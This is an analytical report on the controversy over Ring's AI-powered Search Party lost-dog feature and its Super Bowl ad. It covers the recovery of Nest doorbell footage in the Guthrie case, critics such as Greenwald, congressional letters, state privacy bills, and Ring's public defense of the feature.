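Tom's Guide has the most plausible explanation for why the footage existed. Even without a subscription, a Nest doorbell like Guthrie's saves about three hours of clips, triggered by events such as motion, on Google's servers. Google then deletes the clips, but as on a computer's hard drive, deleted files remain until new data overwrites them. Android Authority wrote that this kind of recording requires a subscription and that the footage "shouldn't have technically existed." Tom's Guide is probably right, since CBS News also described a free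 plan that keeps video for a few hours.

*Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026) cites Stacey Higginbotham, a cybersecurity specialist at Consumer Reports, who said Google routinely purges the footage of people without subscriptions, but that police who ask in time can still get it, much as one can retrieve an email from the trash. Google's privacy policy says that footage can stay on its servers for varying lengths of time and warns users that they may not see any indicator when a camera is sending video to the company.

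Later reports suggest that the footage was nearly lost. In July, Moorman (2026) reported in *Nancy Guthrie case* that FBI director Kash Patel had complained that delays in bringing in his agents may have deprived investigators of valuable doorbell video. Local authorities dispute this, according to IBTimes UK's *Did Police Blunder Cost Nancy Guthrie Search Key Video?* (2026), and Patel has a motive for blaming them. But a commentator in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Nancy Guthrie video may have been erased after FBI kept out* reasoned that if Google recovered this clip from a cache when it was almost gone, other clips had probably already been lost.

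### Greenwald's essay

Greenwald was one of the journalists who reported the documents that National Security Agency (NSA) contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. His essay on Ring and Nest appeared on February 13. Two days earlier, The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, had already discussed the two together in an article that mistakenly described the advertised feature as facial recognition. Greenwald built a much larger argument on the pairing.

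In *Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest*, Greenwald writes that people who had bought Ring cameras to watch their own homes were shocked to learn from the ad that the cameras could link up into a "surveillance dragnet" covering a neighborhood, or even a city or state. In his view, Amazon revealed this by accident, through a graphic meant to be heartwarming.

This claim still holds, although the search runs on Ring's servers rather than between cameras, and no owner can look through a neighbor's camera. The ACLU's account is more accurate, attributing the new power of cameras to machine vision combined with the centralizing of data in the cloud. Central storage is little comfort to owners, because if one company holds the video, the limit on how far a search can reach looks like a rule that Ring sets and could change.

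Greenwald's most obvious error is writing that Amazon stressed that the feature was available only to people who "opt-in." It is on by default. He could have learned this from EFF's post, which he quotes twice, and the ACLU got it right the same day. He may have been thinking of the camera owner's later choice about whether to share a clip.

Correcting the mistake strengthens his argument that Ring owners didn't fully understand what their cameras were doing. If owners had opted in, they would already have known about the network, and the ad would have had much less to reveal to them.

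Greenwald also misapplies a quotation. In a passage about the ad, he quotes EFF as saying that "Ring's program" may violate state biometric privacy laws, but EFF wrote that about Familiar Faces. Without that quotation, his essay contains no legal objection to Search Party itself.

Greenwald cites the Nest case as evidence that data can remain after it is deleted. He writes that many people would rather not give Google a permanent record of when they come and go and who visits them, and that they had understood a camera without a subscription would keep nothing beyond a few hours. Yet the FBI "somehow magically" had Guthrie's video days later. He asks why Google was storing it at all, and repeats a saying that Patrick Johnson, a former NSA data researcher, had quoted to CBS: "data is never deleted, it's just renamed."

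A more modest version of the argument holds up. Someone who turns down a subscription can't know when her video is really gone, and until it is, the company may be able to recover it for the police. But the saying can't be literally true if investigators lost other clips by waiting. The case also doesn't show that Google was keeping a secret archive of its nonpaying customers, since leftover data from the free plan would explain it.

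All of this is harder to apply to Ring. The case involved another company and a single camera at the victim's own home, with no AI search of anyone else's recordings. It doesn't show how long deleted video lasts on Amazon's servers. Both companies keep customers' video in the cloud, so the question is fair to ask of Ring, but the FTC's 2023 case is better evidence of how Ring has treated recordings.

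Greenwald's main argument from these two episodes is that Americans are being led into a "state-corporate" surveillance system more invasive than the one Snowden exposed. He also cites Palantir's growing federal contracts and the facial recognition that border officers use in airports and ICE uses on the streets. He says he gave up Google's Gemini chatbot after a few weeks because it had assembled what he considered a dossier on his life and once remarked on how late he was working. Greenwald says the Snowden stories forced technology companies to improve users' privacy, but that the government and the companies calculated that people would eventually stop paying attention. He thinks they have been right so far.

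Together, Search Party and the recovery of the Nest video show that companies now hold a great deal of intimate video and that the police can get some of it. They don't show a joint system of corporate and government surveillance, and Greenwald offers no measure by which today's surveillance is "stronger" than that of 2013. Snowden's documents described secret government programs, some of which drew on data held by technology companies. Search Party is a company's product, and the government has no role in its searches. The Nest video was recovered in a criminal investigation that involved no network of cameras.

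Ring's dealings with police technology companies would have been stronger evidence for Greenwald's argument. He mentions them only to say that the backlash had prevented Amazon, for now, from sending users' data to a police surveillance firm. He overlooks Axon, which still helps Ring run Community Requests.

### Is trading liberty for security ever worthwhile?

Greenwald concedes that searches without warrants would probably help the police catch more criminals, that giving up privacy "may, in fact, enhance security," and that the Nest footage was of great value to Guthrie's family. But he says the core premise of the West, and of the United States in particular, is that "those trade-offs are never worthwhile." He cites Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty or give me death," though he acknowledges that Henry may never have said it.

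This misdescribes American principles. The Fourth Amendment forbids *unreasonable* searches and lets a judge approve others when there is probable cause, so the Bill of Rights itself trades some privacy for some security. Greenwald's own example, searches without warrants, implies that searches with warrants are acceptable. Henry's words also give the argument little support, because he was urging Virginians to risk their lives in a war against Britain, which is a different matter from deciding how long a company may keep doorbell video.

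The Guthrie case is also awkward for Greenwald. If the trade is never worthwhile, the FBI should presumably have left the video alone, and he doesn't say that. He could reply that nobody lost any liberty when investigators looked at footage from a missing woman's own porch, which she would surely have wanted them to see. But then his complaint would be about the general practice of storing everyone's video, and it would no longer depend on the claim that no trade is ever worthwhile.

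A better argument is close to the one Greenwald makes. He observes that core rights, including privacy, can seem abstract next to material concerns, "at least until they are gone." When people weigh surveillance one case at a time, they compare a missing grandmother or a lost dog with a small loss spread across millions of strangers. That loss will seem too small to matter in each case, however large the total becomes. This is a good reason to set firm rules in advance and to judge a camera network by everything it makes possible rather than by its most touching success, but it doesn't mean the rules should never allow an exception.

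Gilliard would reject the bargain for another reason, since he doubts that the cameras provide the security. The Guthrie case doesn't settle whether they do. The video gave investigators their only public images of the intruder, but nine months after she disappeared they had still not named a suspect, according to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

The critics' practical advice involves the same tradeoff. The ACLU recommends that people who definitely want a camera choose one that stores video on their own computer, and Michelle Dahl of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told Riddle and Liedtke much the same. That would keep the footage away from Amazon and Google. But whoever took Guthrie's camera would also have taken any video stored only inside it. A recorder elsewhere in the house might have kept a copy if the intruder hadn't found it.

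## What politicians and campaigners demanded

The only public letters to Amazon from members of Congress who objected to the ad are from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi. Both were Democrats in a Republican-controlled Congress and could not make the company answer. Neither asked Ring to stop switching Search Party on by default. A New York state senator did, but her office said her bill was not a response to the ad. In Minnesota, a law student credited the ad with inspiring a package of bills, but the bills were about a year older than the ad. The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted people to get rid of their Ring cameras, or at least switch them off for Halloween.

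### Markey and facial recognition

Markey first asked Amazon in 2019 whether it planned to put facial recognition in Ring's products, and the company declined to answer. After Amazon announced Familiar Faces, he wrote to Jassy on October 31, 2025, three months before the Super Bowl, and urged him to abandon the feature, which he called "not worth the vast surveillance web that it enables." He also asked 13 questions about consent, bias and police access, and gave Amazon until November 21 to reply.

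Amazon (2025) replied on the day of the deadline, in a letter from Brian Huseman, its vice president for public policy. He wrote that Ring does not train its algorithms on customers' biometric data unless they have expressly agreed, as in beta trials, and that it has no way to give police a live view from a camera. He also wrote that Ring tests its face recognition on people of different ages, genders and ethnicities but does not publish detailed results.

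Huseman answered other questions less directly. When Markey asked about outside audits, Huseman described only internal reviews. Markey also asked whether Amazon shares biometric data with law enforcement, including the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. Huseman referred him to the guidelines on Ring's website instead of answering yes or no, though this question bore most directly on what people came to fear in February.

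Huseman gave a full count of the organizations on the Neighbors Public Safety Service, which agencies use to communicate with residents in the Neighbors app. He counted 2,723 police departments, 626 fire departments, 27 social service agencies and 157 others, including theater and music groups, but only 43 animal services.

Senator Edward J. Markey published the reply on December 10, the week Familiar Faces came out. His office's press release, *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), focused on delivery drivers, including Amazon's own, whose faces Ring might scan every time they dropped off a package.

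The Super Bowl ad gave him the chance to repeat his demand when far more people were listening. In his letter to Jassy of February 11, Markey (2026) summed up the public's message as "Get this creepy technology away from our homes." He then listed four things that he said Amazon had admitted in November:

| Markey's account | What Amazon wrote |
|---|---|
| Owners choose whether to use Familiar Faces, but the people it scans have no say | Ring reminds owners that the law may require them to get consent |
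| Owners can keep face scans indefinitely | Ring keeps a named face until the owner deletes it, and removes unnamed faces after 30 days |
| People who want their data deleted must ask every owner separately | People who appear in a recording should contact the camera's owner |
| Law enforcement agencies on the Neighbors service rose from 2,161 in 2022 to 2,723 | There are 2,723 police departments (the letter has no earlier figure) |

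Markey's list is mostly fair, but he left out the 30-day limit for unnamed faces, the part of the answer most favorable to Amazon. The Record's *Lawmaker calls facial recognition on doorbell cameras a ‘privacy nightmare’* had also led with indefinite storage. The limit may not be 30 days, though, because Ring told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it could be as long as 180.

The number of police departments that can post to Neighbors grew about 26% in three years, but this doesn't measure how many ask residents for video. Pogue's figure for Community Requests was lower, at about 2,000.

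In his February letter responding to the Search Party ad, Markey asked Amazon to end Familiar Faces, a feature the ad didn't show. He connected the two by arguing that the technology behind Search Party could "just as easily" search for people. In the last line, he called on the company to discontinue "these dangerous features," in the plural, but the accompanying press release names only Familiar Faces (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

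Markey had good reason to oppose Familiar Faces, which collects biometric data from people who never agreed to it. The ACLU agreed with him in the post on the ACLU of Utah site. But Amazon could have done everything he clearly asked for and kept searching its customers' recordings for dogs by default.

This time Markey asked Amazon no questions and set no deadline for a reply. When Ring ended its partnership with Flock the next day, he called the decision "a good first step" in a statement from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) and said that Amazon must end facial recognition in its doorbells, "full stop." Amazon did not do so. By April, Ring had launched Familiar Faces, its facial recognition feature, in the United Kingdom, according to a TechRadar article cited in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a class action complaint over the feature.

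Markey sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, but a single member of the minority can't issue a subpoena. His influence comes from publicity and persistence, which had produced some modest reforms after 2019. Laws have done more in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, where people already have what Markey was asking for. All three places restrict the use of biometric data, and Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces there, according to *Ring Lawsuit Claims ‘Familiar Faces’ Feature Violates ‘Basic Notions’ of Consumer Privacy*.

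### Krishnamoorthi's seven requests

Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Siminoff on February 26. Unlike Markey, he focused on Search Party, and he asked for information rather than changes to the product.

Krishnamoorthi's main complaint was about consent. He wrote that Search Party searches a whole neighborhood's recordings with only "passive consent" from the cameras' owners, who must take six steps in the app to turn it off (Krishnamoorthi, 2026). Their neighbors may not know about it. He pointed out that Ring cameras also record around hospitals, schools, clinics and courthouses, and he quoted Siminoff's leaked remark about zeroing out crime.

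Krishnamoorthi, who was already investigating Flock, cited a Texas case to explain why he had objected to Ring's planned link with Flock, which Ring had canceled two weeks earlier. Texas authorities had used Flock's network of 83,000 license plate cameras, including some in states that protect abortion access, to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The case involved no doorbell cameras.

He exaggerated when he said that Search Party creates "a 24/7 surveillance network," a description that better fits Ring's cameras themselves. Searches start only when someone reports a missing dog, and they last a few hours.

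Krishnamoorthi gave Ring until March 12, two weeks away, to provide:

1. an explanation of how its devices collect, classify and track video, including for Search Party;
2. an explanation of how it decides what personally identifiable information to store, and whether it trains AI on that information;
3. its policies on storing footage and giving others access, including whether police need a warrant, subpoena or court order;
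4. documents and communications about using Search Party or other features to identify people;
5. a description of the footage it shares with Flock and what Flock may do with it;
6. a description of how it responds to requests from ICE, the border and postal authorities and other law enforcement agencies;
7. any contracts or agreements with those agencies.

The fourth request is the most important. Critics who expect Ring to start searching for people have had to argue from its history and one leaked email. Internal documents could show whether anyone at the company has planned this, or whether Ring considered and rejected it. A company is unlikely to hand over such documents unless forced to. Ring had already publicly answered parts of the fifth and seventh requests, saying it never sent customers' video to Flock and has no partnership with ICE. But a contract, or a formal statement to Congress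 that none exists, would be better evidence than a press statement.

Krishnamoorthi could not force Ring to do any of this. He was the ranking member of a House Oversight subcommittee, which means he was its most senior member from the minority party. He reminded Siminoff that the Oversight Committee can investigate "any matter" at "any time," but that power belongs to the committee, and the Republican majority decides when to use it. He sent copies of the letter to James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, and Glenn Grothman, who chairs the subcommittee. Neither seems to have taken up the matter. (The letter also mentions another committee's authority over federal elections, which has nothing to do with doorbells and was probably left over from an earlier letter.)

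Krishnamoorthi wrote to Huseman about Ring in February 2020, when he was in a stronger position because Democrats held the House and he chaired a subcommittee. In 2026 he complained that Ring had failed to put stronger protections in place since then.

Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office made his letter public the day after he sent it, in *Krishnamoorthi Raises Alarm Over Ring's New AI "Search Party" Feature* (2026). Neither he nor Ring appears to have published a reply. Ring may have answered privately, but Markey released Amazon's November letter within three weeks of getting it, and a substantial reply to Krishnamoorthi would have been at least as newsworthy.

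### Republicans, federal bills and regulators

No Republican in Congress seems to have sent Ring a public letter about the ad, although conservative writers had attacked it as fiercely as liberals had. A letter from a Republican committee chairman would have worried Amazon more, since he could have followed it with a subpoena.

Several federal bills from early 2026 dealt with related subjects, though none seems to have come from the backlash. Three days before the Super Bowl, Ars Technica's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026) reported that a few Senate Democrats wanted to ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using facial recognition and similar technologies. The ban would also cover information from biometric systems run by others, so immigration officers could not use a match from Ring's Familiar Faces. They could still watch an ordinary doorbell clip that local police had passed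 on, but not run face recognition on it.

In March, Senators Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to renew a foreign intelligence law with new warrant requirements. Biometric Update also described a bill that would require warrants for government searches of many kinds of personal data, including biometric identifiers. Lee's involvement shows that some Republicans want to limit government surveillance. But warrant requirements would restrict only the government, not company searches such as Search Party.

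House Republicans released a national privacy bill in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026), it would give consumers privacy rights under federal law for the first time and override state laws. A strong national law could set the limits on Ring that Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted, but a weak one might remove state protections like those that have kept Familiar Faces out of Illinois and Texas.

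Neither the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which charged Ring in 2023 over staff access to videos, nor any state attorney general seems to have publicly opened a case about Search Party. The June class action concerns Familiar Faces. It alleges that Ring doesn't adequately disclose its collection of face data and so violates Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Private plaintiffs can't enforce Section 5, so they have to rely on other laws, but the FTC could bring such a case directly.

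### New York and California

Rachel May, a Democratic state senator from Syracuse, New York, introduced the bill that best fits the complaints about the ad on February 19, eleven days after the game. Her Consumer Camera Privacy Act would forbid camera companies to turn on any "coordinated surveillance feature" by default. The text published by the New York State Senate would require companies to get the owner's opt-in consent for such a feature separately from the general terms of service.

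The bill would also let owners demand all the footage their cameras had captured and get it within 72 hours, or have it deleted within 30 days, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09267* (2026). It would require a warrant before information from coordinated features could go to the police.

Despite the timing, May's legislative director, Eric van der Vort, told Newsday that the bill was a response to broader concerns rather than to the Ring ad. He said camera companies were moving toward searchable neighborhood networks and cited "recent marketing and public attention" as a sign of the change, presumably meaning Ring's marketing. May's staff may have been working on the bill before the Super Bowl, but the ad clearly helped them explain it. Amazon did not respond to Newsday's request for comment.

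An opt-in rule would probably hurt Search Party more than any of the demands from Congress. The feature needs many cameras in a neighborhood, and most people leave default settings alone. With far fewer cameras taking part, a search would be less likely to find a lost dog.

The bill passed the State Senate on June 2 and went to the Assembly the same day, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *S 9267* (2026). Assembly member Torres had introduced a matching bill in March, the New York State Assembly's *consumer camera privacy act* (2026), which went to the consumer affairs committee. If the Assembly doesn't pass the measure before the two-year session closes at the end of 2026, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

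New York legislators were interested in doorbell cameras before Search Party existed. A bill from Assemblywoman Catalina Cruz, a Queens Democrat, would stop police from getting recordings without a warrant or the owner's specific consent, and would cancel any company contract terms that allow such access (Whittaker, 2025, *Lawmaker Seeks Limits On Doorbell Camera Access*). The bill would have little effect on Community Requests, because owners already choose what to send.

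California Assemblymember Joe Patterson, a Republican, proposed AB 2062, a bill to stop security camera companies from giving third parties access to a customer's video without consent. An amended version in CalMatters' bill database would require express consent and extend the requirement to adult residents of rental homes, with an exception for court orders. It would also bar companies from enrolling customers by default in features that distribute their footage.

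That may not ban Search Party's default setting, even though it sounds as if it would. Ring checks the recordings on its own servers and shares a clip only if the camera's owner agrees, so it could argue that the default setting distributes nothing. May's bill avoids this problem by regulating the coordinated feature itself. LegiList's *AB 2062* lists the latest action on Patterson's bill as April 13, when it was in the Assembly's privacy committee.

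### Minnesota's five bills

Two days after the Super Bowl, FOX 9 reported in *Ring's AI feature raises privacy alarms* that Minnesota had no law to stop private companies from sharing data like Ring video, and that the ad had prompted legislators to consider one. It didn't name the legislators.

On March 9, a bipartisan group presented five technology bills at the state capitol. University of Minnesota law student Ella Stromberg wrote in *The “Search Party” Backfire* that lawmakers led by Senators Erin Maye Quade, a Democrat, and Eric Lucero, a Republican, had introduced the package "in response" to the controversy.

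The five bills Stromberg cites were almost certainly not a response to the ad, since her own footnotes date them all to 2025. She considers SF 1120 the most relevant to Ring, and FastDemocracy's *SF 1120* (2025) dates it to February 6, 2025, a year before the ad and months before Amazon announced Search Party. LegiPlex's *Minnesota Senate Bill SF1120* (2025) also lists versions from an earlier legislature. In MPR News' *Slate of bills looking to regulate AI introduced at Minnesota Capitol* (2026), Maye Quade said she had been working on regulating technology companies for all four years of her first term. She complained of "constant data surveillance" but talked mostly about children and chatbots and did not mention Ring.

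Four of the five bills would regulate uses of AI unrelated to cameras. They would bar children from chatbots, stop health insurers from using AI to decide what care is medically necessary, ban AI systems that continually adjust prices, and make businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI.

SF 1120 concerns a different kind of surveillance. It would ban what people often call reverse warrants, which police use to look for suspects starting from a place or a search term. *Bill Summary H.F. 103* (Hopkins, 2026), an analysis of the matching House bill, describes the two methods covered. In a reverse-location search, the government asks a company about all the electronic devices in an area at a given time. In a reverse-keyword search, it asks about everyone who looked up a certain phrase online. People could sue for $1,000 per violation if the government obtained their data unlawfully.

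A search for a lost dog is neither of these and does not involve the government. Search Party is similar in that it also goes through the data of many uninvolved people to find one target. But the bill would not have applied to Search Party, and none of the five bills would have filled the gap in Minnesota law that FOX 9 had described.

The ad might still have helped an old bill get attention, but the start of the legislature's 2026 session is a simpler explanation. The House version had not moved for a year when it gained a new sponsor on February 19, and a committee approved it on March 2. FOX 9's report on the senators' presentation of the package, *MN lawmakers introduce AI regulations aimed at protecting children, curtailing surveillance*, didn't mention Ring either.

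Police groups opposed SF 1120. Stromberg reports that the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension warned of "extensive negative consequences" for solving complex crimes. On March 9, Maye Quade told MPR that she expected success that day, but the Senate's judiciary committee set the bill aside. The House bill stalled in its second committee. The last entry in the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 103* (2025) is the addition of another sponsor on March 25.

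Both versions died when the two-year legislative session ended in May. PolicyRisk's *Government entities prohibited from requesting or obtaining reverse-location information* lists the House bill as failed. The chatbot bill got further, clearing its Senate committees by April 7, but the timeline in Minnesota Family Council's *Outlawing Chatbot Companies from having Minor Users* (2026) shows no floor vote. Most measures failed that session, with LegiScan's *Minnesota Legislature* counting only 160 completed out of 10,589 introduced.

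### Fight for the Future

The digital rights group Fight for the Future had no more legal power over Amazon than Markey did, so it tried to change the behavior of Ring's customers. It also asked for more than the politicians did.

Five days after Ring announced the end of its Flock deal, Fight for the Future published *Notorious Surveillance Company Amazon Cancels Ring-Flock Partnership* (2026), in which campaigner Leila Nashashibi said activists also had to go after Axon, Amazon and other companies that help ICE. The group objected that Ring was keeping its partnership with Axon, and with it Community Requests. It said the feature was exactly what privacy advocates had spent years fighting and had temporarily shut down in 2024.

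Much of the statement was about Flock. The group said that more than two dozen cities had switched off their license plate cameras or canceled contracts. It offered a guide to starting a local campaign and a petition aimed at Lowe's, the hardware chain. Local campaigns are a sensible way to put pressure on Flock, because a city council can vote to cancel a contract. For Ring's millions of separate customers, the group produced a door hanger that people could print to start a conversation with their neighbors.

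Fight for the Future used *Ring = ICE*, a web page designed as a safety advisory, to tell everyone in the United States to turn off their Ring cameras for Halloween "to avoid complicity with ICE surveillance and deportation" of their immigrant neighbors. The group said it wanted trick-or-treating children and their families to be safe. The page's artwork dates from October 2025, so the campaign probably began before the ad. The group later added the Super Bowl backlash and other events of 2026 to the page.

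The page's title claims much more than Fight for the Future can show. The group cites no case in which ICE obtained Ring footage. It says that the Flock partnership made "every doorbell and porch a tool of ICE surveillance," but Ring canceled the integration before it launched. Its remaining evidence is that Axon has ties to Customs and Border Protection. Those ties are a reason to ask where video goes after a camera owner sends it to the police, but they don't show that any has reached immigration officers.

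Turning a camera off for one night would keep that evening's visitors out of Ring's recordings, but it wouldn't affect video already stored or recorded on other days. The group seems to have understood this, because it also urged people to get rid of their Ring cameras. It acknowledged that this was a lot to ask and recommended end-to-end encryption for owners who weren't ready. That is the page's most useful advice for most owners. Ring can't analyze video it can't decrypt, so encryption should also keep a camera's recordings out of Search Party.

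Like Markey, Fight for the Future wants Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default. When Ring announced an encryption system called TAKE in August 2026, the group called it "absolutely a victory" for the people who had campaigned against the company. But the group said Ring would still hold the key to each video for 24 hours, during which police could ask for the footage, hackers could get at it and Ring's employees could watch it.

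## How Ring and Amazon defended the feature

Ring and Amazon answered the ad's critics mainly by explaining how Search Party works. They said it looks for dogs and can't identify people, and that each camera's owner decides whether to share a clip. Most of this is accurate, but Ring's software has already searched an owner's recordings by the time she makes that decision.

### The case for Search Party

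Jassy wrote on X that millions of dogs go missing every year and that the options for finding them are "often painfully limited." He called the feature a "compelling" use of AI, according to PetaPixel, and Briefly's *Amazon CEO says the pet-finder AI tool on Ring Doorbells* quotes him describing the 99 dogs found in 90 days as a "good example of real-world impact." In Amazon's announcement, Siminoff says that before Search Party, the best an owner could do was drive around the neighborhood shouting the dog's name. His claim overlooks microchips and the posters shown in his own ad.

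Amazon also promised $1 million to equip animal shelters with Ring cameras. It hopes to help the country's more than 4,000 shelters, so the money would average no more than $250 per shelter, about the price of one of Ring's new doorbells, which Techlicious lists at $249.99.

Siminoff had explained the idea more fully months before the ad, in a podcast interview with Nilay Patel reproduced in The Verge's *Let's talk about Ring, lost dogs, and the surveillance state*. He asked Patel to imagine a neighborhood with unlimited resources, where every house had a security guard who had worked there for 10 or 20 years. If a dog got lost, the guards would call each other and one of them would soon find it. Siminoff wanted Ring to do the same thing digitally. Patel asked whether he had considered that this neighborhood "might suck," and Siminoff conceded that it was a fair challenge. The analogy suits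 Search Party well, partly because it includes the constant watching that critics disliked, without which the guards could not find the dog quickly.

After the ad, Ring's spokespeople focused on what the software is designed to detect. TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* quotes one who said that Ring built the detection technology specifically for dogs and that it "does not process human biometrics or track people." Ring made a stronger claim to The Verge, saying the technology is not "capable" of finding people.

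None of the critics seems to have produced evidence that Search Party has ever searched for a person. But Ring's claim that the tool can't recognize people is true only of the software it uses for dogs today, and the company already has another feature, Familiar Faces, that does recognize people. Krishnamoorthi pointed out in his letter to Siminoff that the recordings Search Party searches have people in them, whatever Ring says the tool is for.

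### Who controls the camera?

Siminoff appeared on ABC News two days after the game (*Ring CEO on 'search party' feature and privacy concerns*, 2026). By February 13 he was calling Ring's strategy "privacy first," according to Good Morning America's *Ring privacy concerns after Super Bowl ad backlash* (2026). Over the next week he spoke to CNN, NBC, Fox, The New York Times and Pogue, and he was still giving interviews on the subject in March.

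Siminoff mainly argued that camera owners are in charge. "It's your camera. It's your data. You're controlling it," he told Pogue. In TechCrunch's *Ring's Jamie Siminoff has been trying to calm privacy fears*, he compared an alert to finding a dog in your backyard, reading its collar and deciding whether to call the number. He said that an owner who does nothing has opted out and that nobody will know. He told AARP that asking owners "Do you want to?" was a big part of the invention.

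The comparison to finding a dog in one's yard fits the decision to share a clip, but not the search that comes first. A person who finds a dog has seen it herself, whereas Search Party checks recordings a camera owner may never have watched. If the owner ignores the alert, her clip stays private, but her recordings have already been searched and can be searched again. Most owners are included in these searches by default.

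Some of Siminoff's other statements also blur the distinction between searching recordings and sharing them. He told Pogue that Ring is "not doing this collectively across everything," yet a single lost-dog post sets off a check of recordings from many homes. Newser's *Leaked Ring Email* (2026) reports, in wording that may not be his, that he said Search Party uses clips only from owners who opt in. That is correct if he meant sharing, but if he meant searching, he made the same mistake as Greenwald.

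Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart home devices for The Verge, thinks the default setting undermines his argument. In *After Search Party backlash, Ring is still avoiding the bigger questions*, Tuohy (2026) writes that by turning Search Party on for everyone, Ring showed that "it has the control." It could change other defaults too, and people who walk past a camera may get no choice. Davia Temin, a corporate crisis strategist, was more impressed. She told Holman that a chief executive who wants to give consumers as much control as possible is "as healthy as it gets." She was judging his public relations, and the promise of control was probably his best argument in that respect.

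Siminoff also said Ring had been open about the feature. "We were banging pots outside of our window on this!" he told Pogue, describing the September announcement and the emails that followed. He has a point, since Tom's Guide's *Ring's new Search Party feature can help you find your lost dog* explained at the time how the searches would work and when they would start. Techlicious was "cautiously optimistic," although it wanted Ring to tackle moderation problems in Neighbors and rebuild trust around privacy. But some people objected to the default even then, and emailing customers about a new feature doesn't mean they agreed to it.

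When Pogue asked about Ring's involvement with ICE, Siminoff answered, "Zero." He said Ring had no connection to ICE, had never given it data, and had no such relationship with other federal agencies. In a written statement, Ring also ruled out giving ICE "videos, feeds, or back-end access." No public evidence contradicts these denials, but they don't cover clips that reach ICE through local police. When TechCrunch raised the possibility of footage reaching immigration agents, Siminoff said that Community Requests go only through local law enforcement, but he didn't address what happens after that.

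Siminoff was less careful about the Guthrie case. *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras* (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that more cameras on Nancy Guthrie's house might have solved it. He added that Ring's network had turned up video of a suspicious car two and a half miles away. But he had also been assuring people that Ring stores no footage without a subscription, and that a script instantly overwrites deleted videos. If so, a Ring camera on the same terms as Guthrie's Nest would have left the FBI with no video of the intruder. Pogue asked whether that would be good or bad. It would be good for privacy but bad for solving the crime, and Siminoff was claiming that Ring helped with both.

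### The map

Siminoff's one clear regret about the ad was the overhead shot of the neighborhood. He told The New York Times that the image may have "triggered" people and that future ads would have fewer maps. He told Pogue that he would instead have shown a customer getting an alert and choosing whether to contact the dog's owner. He told TechCrunch that it wasn't Ring's job "to try to poke anyone."

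His version would have been a better ad. Viewers would have learned that nothing goes to a neighbor automatically, though not that their own cameras were already taking part or where to change that setting.

"Maps are not the problem," Tuohy replied. She worried that Ring's network could become a surveillance tool that police can use, with a record of people's movements that AI can search. She wanted Siminoff to say what limits he would set, but he instead told The Times that Ring hoped to extend Search Party to cats. Quartz criticized the ad more harshly, writing that critics "didn't need to invent a dystopia" because Ring had shown one on television.

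Tuohy is right, and the map was in one way the most informative part of the ad. It showed viewers roughly how many homes a single search can involve, which a close-up of one owner's phone would not have shown.

### Were the critics confused?

Siminoff told Pogue that the backlash was "definitely an overreaction" and that the people overreacting "don't necessarily know how it's working." With AARP he was gentler, calling anxiety about the speed of technology "a fair reaction." Pogue himself takes a middle position. He thinks Ring brought some of the trouble on itself, and he lists seven causes:

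1. the timing, with ICE's conduct fresh in people's minds;
2. the graphic;
3. the name, since search parties usually hunt for people (he suggests Puppy Patrol or Fido Finder);
4. confusion with Community Requests, which does look for people;
5. the Flock deal, which many people didn't know was dead;
6. the recovery of video from Guthrie's Nest camera, which another company made;
7. Ring's record, including the FTC case.

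The fourth, fifth and sixth causes all involve people blaming Search Party for something else, and some people certainly did. The Associated Press felt the need to explain that the feature "was not related to Flock." After Ring had canceled the Flock deal, MarTech's *How to wreck your brand in 30 seconds* repeated a claim about Flock and Ring footage like the one made by Nelson, the WeRateDogs founder. It said that data obtained through channels like the Flock integration had reached ICE, the FBI and the Navy. The integration never launched, so none of that data can have come through it.

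Confusion explains much less of the better-informed criticism. Pogue opens his article with three examples. Inc. wrote that expanding the search to people would not be "a major technical leap." The ACLU asked about searches for people in political T-shirts. The Ringer warned that police, including ICE, could get footage from Ring's cameras. None of these objections depends on mistaking Search Party for another product. 404 Media and Solove also understood that the ad was about finding dogs.

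Markey knew from his earlier exchange with Amazon that Familiar Faces was separate from Search Party, though he may seem to have confused them because he responded to an ad about dogs by demanding an end to facial recognition. EFF also knew they were separate. Explaining the alert to these critics again would not have changed their minds.

Pogue's list omits two major concerns. One is the default setting, which people had been complaining about since October, although he tells readers how to switch the feature off. The other is the fear that Ring would extend the search to people, even though Siminoff told Pogue in the same interview that he had considered a version for missing children and people with dementia.

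The PeakMetrics data partly supports Pogue, since posts about Flock were far more hostile than posts about the ad. But people could be angry about Flock without being confused, because on the night of the Super Bowl, Ring still intended to go through with its deal with Flock.

Pogue also repeated one of Siminoff's mistakes, writing in his article that 78 percent of Americans have home security cameras. When a reader asked for a source, Pogue said that the number came from Siminoff and that the real figure was just over half. The 78 percent seems to be the share of people who would pay more for a home with a security camera.

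### How many dogs?

Ninety-nine dogs in 90 days is 1.1 a day, or about 400 a year. Briefly's *Ring's Super Bowl Ad Prompted a Public Freakout* describes critics who set Ring's count against the ad's 10 million missing pets and got a success rate below 0.01 percent. They were right, and the exact figure is lower still. Amazon's count of more than a million lost-or-found pet reports a year in the Ring app gives a fairer comparison:

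| Compared with | Number in 90 days | Dogs found, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All missing pets in the US (10 million a year) | about 2.5 million | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |
| Lost or found pets reported in the Ring app (1 million a year) | about 250,000 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |

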